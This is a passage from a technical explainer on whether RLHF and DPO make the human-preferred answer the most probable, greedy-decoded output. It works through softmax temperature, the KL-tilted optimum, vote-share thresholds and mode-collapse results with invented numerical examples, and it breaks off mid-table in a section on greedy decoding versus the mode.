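# Whether RLHF makes the preferred answer the most likely one at temperature zero

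## What temperature zero selects and what RLHF trains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Temperature is a setting applied when the finished model writes, and raising it makes the output more random. At temperature zero, the model picks the single most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step.

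If RLHF trains a model toward what people prefer, one might expect its most probable output to be the preferred answer, which temperature zero would then select. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for a way to get preferred answers with the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Temperature zero alone could make matters worse, because a model that leans even slightly toward the misconception would then assert it every time.

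RLHF usually moves probability toward preferred answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer at temperature zero is the one people want. That depends on the starting model, how strongly training kept the new model close to it, and the updates the optimiser made.

### From scores to a token

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands of them. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it computes one score, called a logit, for each token. The scores can be any real numbers, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

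$$p_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T=1$ the formula gives the model's unmodified probabilities.

Suppose a model that has learned a common mistake is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter. The scores here are invented.

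| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Canberra | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

Cooling the model takes the correct answer from about one try in four to never. It could not have done anything else. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_T(a)}{p_T(b)}=\exp\left(\frac{z_a-z_b}{T}\right)$$

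and since $T$ is positive, this ratio is above 1 exactly when $z_a$ is larger than $z_b$. Temperature stretches or shrinks the lead. Sydney is 2.7 times as probable as Canberra at $T=1$, 7.4 times at $T=0.5$ and about 22,000 times at $T=0.1$, but no temperature swaps the two. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove a converse as well: among linear transformations of the scores, temperature scaling is the only kind that never changes which option comes first. If Canberra is to win for this prompt at temperature zero, something has to change the scores themselves, and that is a job for training.

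Strictly, the formula has no value at $T=0$, because it would divide by zero. "Temperature zero" is shorthand for the limit, in which all the probability lands on the top token. (If two tokens tie exactly for first place the limit splits the probability between them, and a program needs some rule for choosing.) The usual name for taking the top token at every step is greedy decoding. With $x$ for the prompt and $\hat y_{<t}$ for the tokens already chosen, the rule at step $t$ is

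$$\hat y_t=\arg\max_{v}\; p(v\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding does not always find the mode, the single most probable complete answer. A complete answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text-generation methods, classes greedy decoding as an approximate search for the mode.

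Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, objects to the common description of a language model as a predictor of the next best word, because the model computes a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and picking one word from it is a separate decision with its own aims. RLHF trains the distribution, and greedy decoding is a rule for picking a word from it afterwards.

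### How RLHF changes the scores

The standard recipe has three stages. A pretrained model continues text, which may not produce an answer. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good answers to a range of prompts and train the model to make those answers more probable, token by token. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token of a demonstration counts equally. This stage therefore does not grade one answer against another. The resulting model normally becomes the reference model, a fixed baseline for measuring how far later training moves the model.

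Next come the comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. To turn such choices into a number that training can use, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap:

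$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic curve. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of these figures, so the comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

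Nobody observes the hidden rewards, so developers fit a reward model to the labellers' choices. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer of a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the fitting procedure minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which pushes the reward of preferred answers above that of rejected ones by about as much as the labellers' agreement warrants. From here on the reward model stands in for human judgement.

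The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second: it is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over answers that the model in training produces. Say the reference model gave some answer a probability of 2% and training has raised it to 20%. The log ratio for that answer is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats (a nat is the unit of natural-log probability).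 With the coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1, that takes 0.23 off the answer's reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes departures cheaper and lets the reward count for more.

The RLHF Book reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, on roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Greedy decoding is not part of the RLHF objective. Training raises the average reward over sampled answers, not the reward of the most likely answer specifically. The reward also applies to the finished answer, whereas greedy decoding picks one token at a time. Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Because of this penalty, even a perfect optimiser would produce a reweighted version of the reference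 model's probabilities, so answers the reference model strongly favoured start with an advantage.

(Readers of the theory will also meet the phrase "greedy sampling", which in papers such as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, means acting on current estimates without an exploration bonus, and does not mean greedy decoding.)

### Direct preference optimisation

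The pipeline above is cumbersome. Wang and colleagues count four models that PPO has to keep in memory at once: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model and a further model that estimates expected reward. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a shortcut. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the reward gap between two answers equals $\beta$ times the difference in their log ratios of trained to reference probability. One can therefore put the log ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the rewards and train the language model on the comparisons directly:

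$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. The reference model and $\beta$ keep their roles.

The loss measures how much the relative probability of the two answers has changed from the reference model. Suppose the reference model made the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one, and training has cut that ratio to 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49, but the rejected answer is still more probable than the preferred one.

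DPO also changes where the training answers come from. PPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers the current model has just sampled, so if the model drifts toward a new kind of answer, the reward model scores it. Basic DPO is off-policy. It trains on pairs collected beforehand, and an answer outside those pairs gets no direct correction, however probable it becomes. (Wang and colleagues reserve "off-policy" for samples from a different model and call a fixed dataset "offline".) Iterative versions of DPO, however, draw fresh pairs from the current model during training.

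In current practice, either method is one of several training stages. The RLHF Book describes a sequence of instruction tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking a mathematical answer or running code against tests. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, a million on-policy preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with verifiable rewards. The final stage of DeepSeek R1's training mixed verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models. A released model's greedy output therefore reflects all of its training, and attributing that output to RLHF requires a comparison with the checkpoint from just before preference training.

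### Three claims that are easy to run together

"RLHF made the preferred answer more likely" can mean at least three things: that the answer became more probable than it was in the reference model, that it became more probable than the answer the labeller rejected, or that greedy decoding now returns it.

This example returns to the Australian question, with a weaker reference model and one-token answers, so that the greedy choice is also the most probable answer. The labeller chose "Canberra" over "Melbourne" and was not shown "Sydney". The four trained models below are invented too.

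| Model | Canberra (preferred) | Melbourne (rejected) | Sydney (not compared) | More probable than before? | More probable than the rejected answer? | Greedy choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 30% | 60% | – | no | no |
| P | 20% | 30% | 50% | yes | no | no |
| Q | 35% | 20% | 45% | yes | yes | no |
| R | 50% | 15% | 35% | yes | yes | yes |
| S | 8% | 2% | 90% | no | yes | no |

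In model P, the preferred answer is twice as likely as before training but still less likely than the rejected one. In model Q, it is now more likely than the rejected answer, but Sydney is still the most likely answer overall. Someone who samples from Q at $T=1$ will see Canberra about three and a half times as often as before and reasonably conclude that the training worked. At temperature zero, Q answers "Sydney" both before and after training.

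Model S shows that the claims also can't be ranked so that each implies the ones below it. Canberra has gone from a third as probable as Melbourne to four times as probable, yet its own probability has fallen. The DPO loss on this pair would be lower for S than for Q, because the ratio of Canberra's probability to Melbourne's has risen more. The preferred answer can also be the greedy answer without training having made it so. If a reference model already gave Canberra 60%, that probability could fall by ten percentage points and the model would still return Canberra.

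The third claim differs even more from the other two when answers are many tokens long, as most real answers are, because greedy decoding can miss an answer even when that answer is the mode. Developers commonly watch the average reward during training, but a rise in it doesn't show whether any of the three claims holds for a particular prompt. The reward is averaged over prompts and samples, so it can rise because the worst answers became rare while the most likely answer stayed the same.

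## When the training objective puts the preferred answer on top

If the optimiser worked perfectly and the reward model measured human preference without error, the trained model would sit at the exact maximum of the RLHF objective. That maximum has a known formula, which we can use to check, for any prompt, whether the answer people like best is also the most likely one. Even under these ideal conditions, some prompts have a preferred answer that isn't the most likely.

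### The optimum of the objective

Take a single prompt, leave it out of the notation, and assume the model can represent any distribution over answers. With the KL divergence written out as a sum, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

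The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. Its values are positive, but they don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, fixes that and defines

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

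Training cannot change $\log Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has one maximum, at $\pi=\pi^*$. This is the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities toward high reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, call the result well known and credit it to Korbak and colleagues in 2022 and to Rafailov and colleagues. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

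Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, since the sum runs over every possible answer. But it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

So $a$ ends up more probable than $b$ exactly when

$$r(a)-r(b)>\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

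If the reference model favoured $b$, the reward gap has to make up the difference at a price of $\beta$ per nat. To be the mode, $a$ must pass this test against every other answer, including answers no labeller ever saw. Put another way, the mode of the tilted distribution is the answer with the largest value of

$$r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

When RLHF maximizes reward with a KL penalty, the optimal policy's most likely answer is the one with the highest sum of two terms, its reward and β times its log-probability under the reference model, where β is the penalty's weight. If answers are one token long, temperature zero returns this answer. It is the preferred answer, meaning the one with the highest reward, only if no other answer is likely enough under the reference model to make up for its lower reward.

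The formula makes the weaker guarantee that the highest-reward answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model, unless all rewards are equal. Its probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference model. This factor is greater than 1 because the highest-reward answer's $\exp(r/\beta)$ is above that average. The guarantee doesn't extend to an answer that merely won one comparison.

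### Three answers and a range of β

In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.25 and C 0.05, and their rewards are 0, $\ln 3$ and $\ln 9$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 75% of people prefer B to A, 75% prefer C to B, and 90% prefer C to A, so the preferred answer is C, the one the reference model is least likely to write.

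At $\beta=1$ the exponentials are 1, 3 and 9. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.75 and 0.45. Dividing these by their sum, 1.90, gives probabilities of 36.8%, 39.5% and 23.7%. The calculation is the same for other values of $\beta$.

| | A | B | C | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | A |
| β = 2 | 54.6% | 33.7% | 11.7% | A |
| β = 1 | 36.8% | 39.5% | 23.7% | B |
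| β = 0.75 | 25.8% | 39.8% | 34.4% | B |
| β = 0.5 | 10.0% | 32.1% | 57.9% | C |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | C |

With the same people, rewards and starting model, changing only the weight of the penalty produces three different answers at temperature zero.

Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the crossing points. B overtakes A at $\beta=\ln 3/\ln 2.8$, or about 1.07, because A started out 2.8 times as probable as B. C overtakes A at $\ln 9/\ln 14$, about 0.83, but remains less likely than B until $\ln 3/\ln 5$, about 0.68. Comparing only A and C in a model trained at $\beta=0.75$ would show them in the right order, but temperature zero would return B.

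A preferred answer can lose probability even when training is carried out perfectly. Three quarters of people prefer B to A, yet at $\beta=0.1$ B's probability has fallen from 25% to less than 0.01%, because C is better still and takes nearly all the probability.

As $\beta$ falls, the reward of the most likely answer never decreases. If there are finitely many answers and a single best one, a small enough $\beta$ makes that answer the most likely. But developers usually choose one $\beta$ for all prompts, and each prompt has its own threshold. A $\beta$ small enough for the prompt with the lowest threshold also makes the model follow the reward model much more closely on all the others, including where the reward model is wrong.

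### The condition in votes

Rewards are hard to have intuitions about. Vote shares are easier. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the answer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward gap of $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. Putting that into the ratio gives a formula that Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove for both RLHF and DPO:

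$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A 75% majority means odds of 3 to 1. This multiplies the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's by 3 at $\beta=1$, by 9 at $\beta=0.5$, and by 1.7 at $\beta=2$.

One can also solve for the majority an answer needs. If the reference model made the rival $\rho$ times as probable, the preferred answer overtakes it only when

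$$\alpha>\frac{\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

In the example, A started 14 times as probable as C. At $\beta=1$, C needed more than 14/15 of the vote, or 93%, to pass A, but it had 90%. At $\beta=0.5$, the threshold drops to 79%, so C passes A. A bare majority is enough only if the reference model had no preference for the rival.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that $\alpha$ is the true share among people, and that the optimiser reaches the maximum. Chen and colleagues point out that the true share is unknown for most preference datasets, which use one rater per pair or publish only the majority's verdict. They also warn against treating a single vote as unanimity. If everyone prefers one answer, the optimal ratio is infinite, regardless of the reference model. One rater's choice also gives a recorded share of 100%, but it is a very noisy estimate of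 what people in general would choose.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and the probabilities of two such answers can differ by enormous factors. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable. A vote share of $\alpha$ offsets $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ nats of reference preference for the other answer:

| Vote share | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 nats | 0.4 nats | 4 nats |
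| 60% | 0.4 nats | 4.1 nats | 41 nats |
| 75% | 1.1 nats | 11 nats | 110 nats |
| 90% | 2.2 nats | 22 nats | 220 nats |

At $\beta=0.1$, a 75% majority can overturn a reference ratio of about 59,000 to 1, or 11 nats, but that may not be enough for long texts. If each token of a fluent answer lowers its log-probability by half a nat on average, 22 tokens, or about a sentence, lower it by 11 nats. The whole advantage is then gone if the preferred answer is one sentence longer than its rival and otherwise just as natural. This matters because preferred answers tend to be longer, an earlier finding that Chen and colleagues cite when they note that length lowers an answer's probability.

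Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate how often a perfectly optimized model would rank pairs correctly. They applied it to the AlpacaFarm preference dataset, using vote shares and reference probabilities, and tried a range of $\beta$. With the starting model behind Google's Gemma 7B IT, ranking accuracy ran from 67% to 100%, with a median of 93%. With the one behind Zephyr 7B DPO, an openly released chat model, it ran from 90% to 100%. The actual trained models scored far lower. At some values of $\beta$, even perfect training would leave many pairs in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy is also an easier test than whether the preferred answer is the most likely one overall, because it compares that answer with only one alternative at a time.

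### Why cooling the model does not help

The exponent $1/\beta$ in the tilted distribution resembles the $1/T$ in the temperature formula, but a developer who trained with too large a $\beta$ can't necessarily make up for it by sampling at a lower temperature.

That doesn't work. Sampling whole answers from the tilted distribution at temperature $T$ gives probabilities proportional to

$$\pi^*(y)^{1/T}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta T}\right)$$

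whereas training with the smaller coefficient $\beta T$ gives probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta T}\right)$$

Lowering the sampling temperature and training with a smaller $\beta$ can strengthen the reward term equally. But lowering the temperature also strengthens the reference model's preferences by the same factor, so the ranking of answers doesn't change. Training with a smaller $\beta$ strengthens only the reward.

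In the three-answer example, sampling at $T=0.5$ from the model trained at $\beta=1$ yields 39.0% for A, 44.8% for B and 16.1% for C. Training at $\beta=0.5$ instead yields 10.0%, 32.1% and 57.9%. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of C, the best-liked answer, from 24% to 16%, whereas retraining with the lower $\beta$ would raise it to 58%.

A small identity shows what cooling does remove. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts:

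$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. One part of the penalty therefore rewards variety, and the other rewards text the reference model found likely. Sampling whole answers at temperature $T$ turns out to be equivalent to scaling the variety bonus from $\beta$ down to $\beta T$ and leaving the pull toward the reference model at full strength. At $T=0$ the variety bonus is gone and the pull remains, which is why the winner is the answer with the largest $r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. (The equivalence is exact for one-token answers. Over longer answers, cooling each token in turn is a different operation from cooling the whole distribution.)

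### Small gaps and exact ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same ratio to explain why reinforcement learning often leads to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers. They argue that a collapsed model is usually what maximises the objective, so better optimisation would not solve the problem.

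At the optimum, the ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the optimum makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as probable. At that setting, even a small difference in the reward model's ratings can almost entirely determine which of the two answers the model gives, whether or not a person would notice the difference.

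If two answers have exactly equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, and the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any $\beta$. Such ties are normal with verifiable rewards, where every correct solution scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0. Training then takes probability away from wrong answers, but the correct answer that was most likely under the reference model remains the most likely correct answer. Near-ties matter just as much in ordinary preference training, since a good answer can usually be worded in many ways that people like about equally. When the rewards for those wordings are exactly equal, the most likely wording is the one that was already most likely under the reference model.

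GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a model choosing among 100 tokens to check the crossing point for answers that differ in both reward and reference probability. One high-reward region had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The condition predicts a change of order at $\beta=0.25/1.9$, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the first region was more likely after training at $\beta=0.15$, and the second was more likely at $\beta=0.10$.

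The formula also depends on which way round the developer measures the KL divergence. The standard penalty averages over answers from the model in training (the "reverse" KL). The "forward" version averages over answers from the reference model, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations, including GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, may have been estimating it by accident. Its optimum is

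$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

with the constant $\Lambda$, larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Ties still keep their reference ratio. The order of unequal answers can come out differently, though. For the three-answer example at $\beta=1$, the forward penalty gives A about 30%, B 21% and C 49%, so C is already the mode where the standard penalty would have returned B. A value of $\beta$ reported without the type of penalty doesn't determine what ends up on top.

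Some papers describe the KL penalty as contributing to collapse, but others don't. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* contains a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer that had one under the reference model. The optimum does have this property, but even a probability of $10^{-43}$ counts as nonzero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward and says the penalty only counteracts it. These positions are compatible once "collapse" is defined, and none of them changes the condition under which the preferred answer is the most likely one.

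*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which steers the model toward producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Without a KL term, that would make the best-rewarded outcome the most likely one regardless of the reference model. Its lead might be small (rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would give probabilities of 53% and 47%), but any lead is enough at temperature zero. Human preference comparisons, however, fix only the differences between rewards, so "in proportion to reward" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Adding the KL term back would also restore the reference model's influence.

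### Evening out the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Since the condition says how much extra reward an unlikely answer needs to draw level with a likely one, the algorithm simply adds that amount. It works on each batch of sampled answers:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in the batch, pick the one the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, $z$.
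3. Replace the reward of every good answer $y$ with $r(z)+\beta\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$, and leave the other rewards alone.

At the optimum, all good answers then have the same probability. If B and C both count as good in the three-answer example, each gets 34.1% at $\beta=1$ and A gets 31.8%.

MARA removes the reference model's influence on the ranking of good answers, but it also discards people's preferences among them. B and C now tie, though 75% of people prefer C. The answer returned at temperature zero would then depend on a tie-breaking rule or, in a real model, on small errors left over from training. Setting the threshold so high that only C counts as good doesn't help, because C is then its own anchor and its reward stays the same. MARA is more useful to people who draw many samples and want them to differ.

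The paper tests MARA in three settings. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, is trained to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary KL-regularised training, all but one of the runs converged on a single answer, mostly "1", which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. The ordinary runs fit the theory only loosely, because with equal rewards the optimum should keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s rather than eliminate either number. Either that ratio was very lopsided from the start or the optimiser went past the optimum.

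In the second test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts against one reward model, then used a different reward model to score its answers to a separate set of creative prompts. The ordinary algorithms in this test are GRPO and RLOO.

| Model | Training reward | Reward on new prompts | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
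| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward on new prompts and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of answer. The forward version's lead over RLOO is about two standard errors on both measures. The reverse version's lead over GRPO is small enough to be noise, and the reverse version has the lowest semantic diversity in the table.

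The third test was in drug discovery, where a model generates molecules and variety is useful. MARA found on average between 4% and 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established algorithm, depending on the task and the score required. On the strictest setting of one task, MARA found 1,235 and REINVENT found 1,098. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between the five runs of each method, and MARA didn't consistently find more structurally distinct groups of molecules.

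Together, these experiments are decent evidence that changing the target changes the variety of sampled outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues didn't measure greedy outputs, so the experiments aren't evidence about those.

Self-distillation with sampled demonstrations, a newer training method, has an optimum that can penalise unlikely answers more than RLHF's does. A copy of the model is given a correct answer in its prompt and, as the teacher, scores the model's own attempts token by token. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the optimum reweights the reference model's answers by how much the demonstration raises each answer's probability, whereas RLHF reweights them by reward. Common answers tend to resemble the demonstrations, so training can widen the probability gap between two equally correct answers. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO with any positive KL penalty kept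 both, while self-distillation collapsed onto whichever region the starting model slightly favoured, however strong the penalty.

### A prior and some evidence

The tilted distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, the factor $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the likelihood of the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Subtracting the top reward from every reward makes the likelihoods proper probabilities and leaves the posterior unchanged. In the three-answer example at $\beta=1$, the likelihoods of A, B and C become 1/9, 1/3 and 1, and Bayes' rule gives the same 36.8%, 39.5% and 23.7% as before. Training at $\beta=0.5$ squares these likelihoods, as though the same evidence had been observed twice.

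In statistical terms, the best-liked answer is the maximum-likelihood choice, and the mode of the trained model is the maximum a posteriori choice, which takes the prior into account. It is normal for the two to differ when the prior is strong and the evidence is weak.

On this reading, the KL penalty does more than keep training stable. Without it, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward answer, even if the reward recorded human preference perfectly.

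Whether the prior should influence the answer is a separate question. If the model is there to make a decision, the usual advice is to pick the best option, and a preference for familiar wording shouldn't override what people like. Someone who wants varied samples could reward variety directly, since closeness to the reference model is a poor stand-in for it. But if the feedback is unreliable, the prior carries information that the reward lacks about what fluent and factual text looks like, so a weakly supported preference can reasonably lose to a strong prior. For today's reward models, this argument for the prior is the better one, though it supports trusting the posterior as a whole and doesn't show that the posterior's single most probable answer is the one to give people.

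Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as an exponential tilt too, but of the distribution of answer quality. When the objective is stable and matches what people want, he finds, the tilt raises the level of quality. (When users' objectives vary, he argues, concentrating the model on one fixed objective has a cost in flexibility.)

A version of the quality result follows from the formula. For any reward threshold $s$, tilting multiplies the weight of every answer at or above $s$ by at least $\exp(s/\beta)$, and the weight of every answer below $s$ by less. This raises the odds that a sampled answer meets the threshold. The whole distribution of quality therefore moves upward, which is a stronger result than a rise in the average.

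It still doesn't determine which answer is most likely. At $\beta=2$ in the three-answer example, the chance of sampling something at least as good as B rises from 30% to 45%, the chance of C more than doubles, and the average reward rises from 0.38 to 0.63, but temperature zero still returns A, the answer people like least.

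## Why choosing the top token at each step can miss the most probable answer

In most of the examples so far, the answer was a single token, so the greedy choice was also the most probable answer. With longer answers the two can differ, so even a model trained to the exact optimum can fail to write its most probable answer at temperature zero.

### The next-token rule

The tilted distribution gives probabilities for whole answers, but greedy decoding needs a probability for each next token. Write $s$ for the prompt and the tokens chosen so far. The optimal probability of token $v$ coming next is the total probability of all answers that begin with $s$ and then $v$, divided by the total for all answers that begin with $s$. The normaliser $Z$ and the reference probability of $s$ cancel, which leaves

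$$\pi^*(v\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid s,v\big]}{\sum_u \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid s,u\big]}$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ averages over the complete answers $y$ that the reference model would write from that point on. A token gains probability if the reference model's continuations after it tend to score well. A token that leads to the best answer can therefore be less probable than another token if the reference model usually continues it badly.

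The soft value of the continuation is $\beta$ times the logarithm of that average, and it is measured in units of reward. It approaches the ordinary average reward as $\beta$ becomes very large, and the best reward the reference model could reach as $\beta$ approaches zero (*Soft Policy Optimization*, 2025).

A token's soft value can be far from the average reward of its continuations. Suppose every continuation of one token earns a reward of 0.5, while the continuations of another earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, but at $\beta=0.1$ the optimum multiplies the second token's probability by 74 times as much as the first's. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) steers a frozen model using the ordinary average, which would scale both probabilities equally. That rule is optimal for an objective that penalises departure from the frozen model at the next token only,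 so it doesn't give the RLHF optimum.

The numerator of the formula is proportional to the total optimal probability of all answers that start with $s$ followed by $v$. Greedy decoding therefore picks the token whose possible answers have the highest total probability, which may not be the token that leads to the single most probable answer.

### A tree with the mode on the smaller branch

In this invented example, each answer is two tokens long and starts with X or Y. One answer, Y1, has a reward of $\ln 4$ and all the others have a reward of 0, so 80% of people prefer Y1 to any given alternative.

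| Answer | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 |
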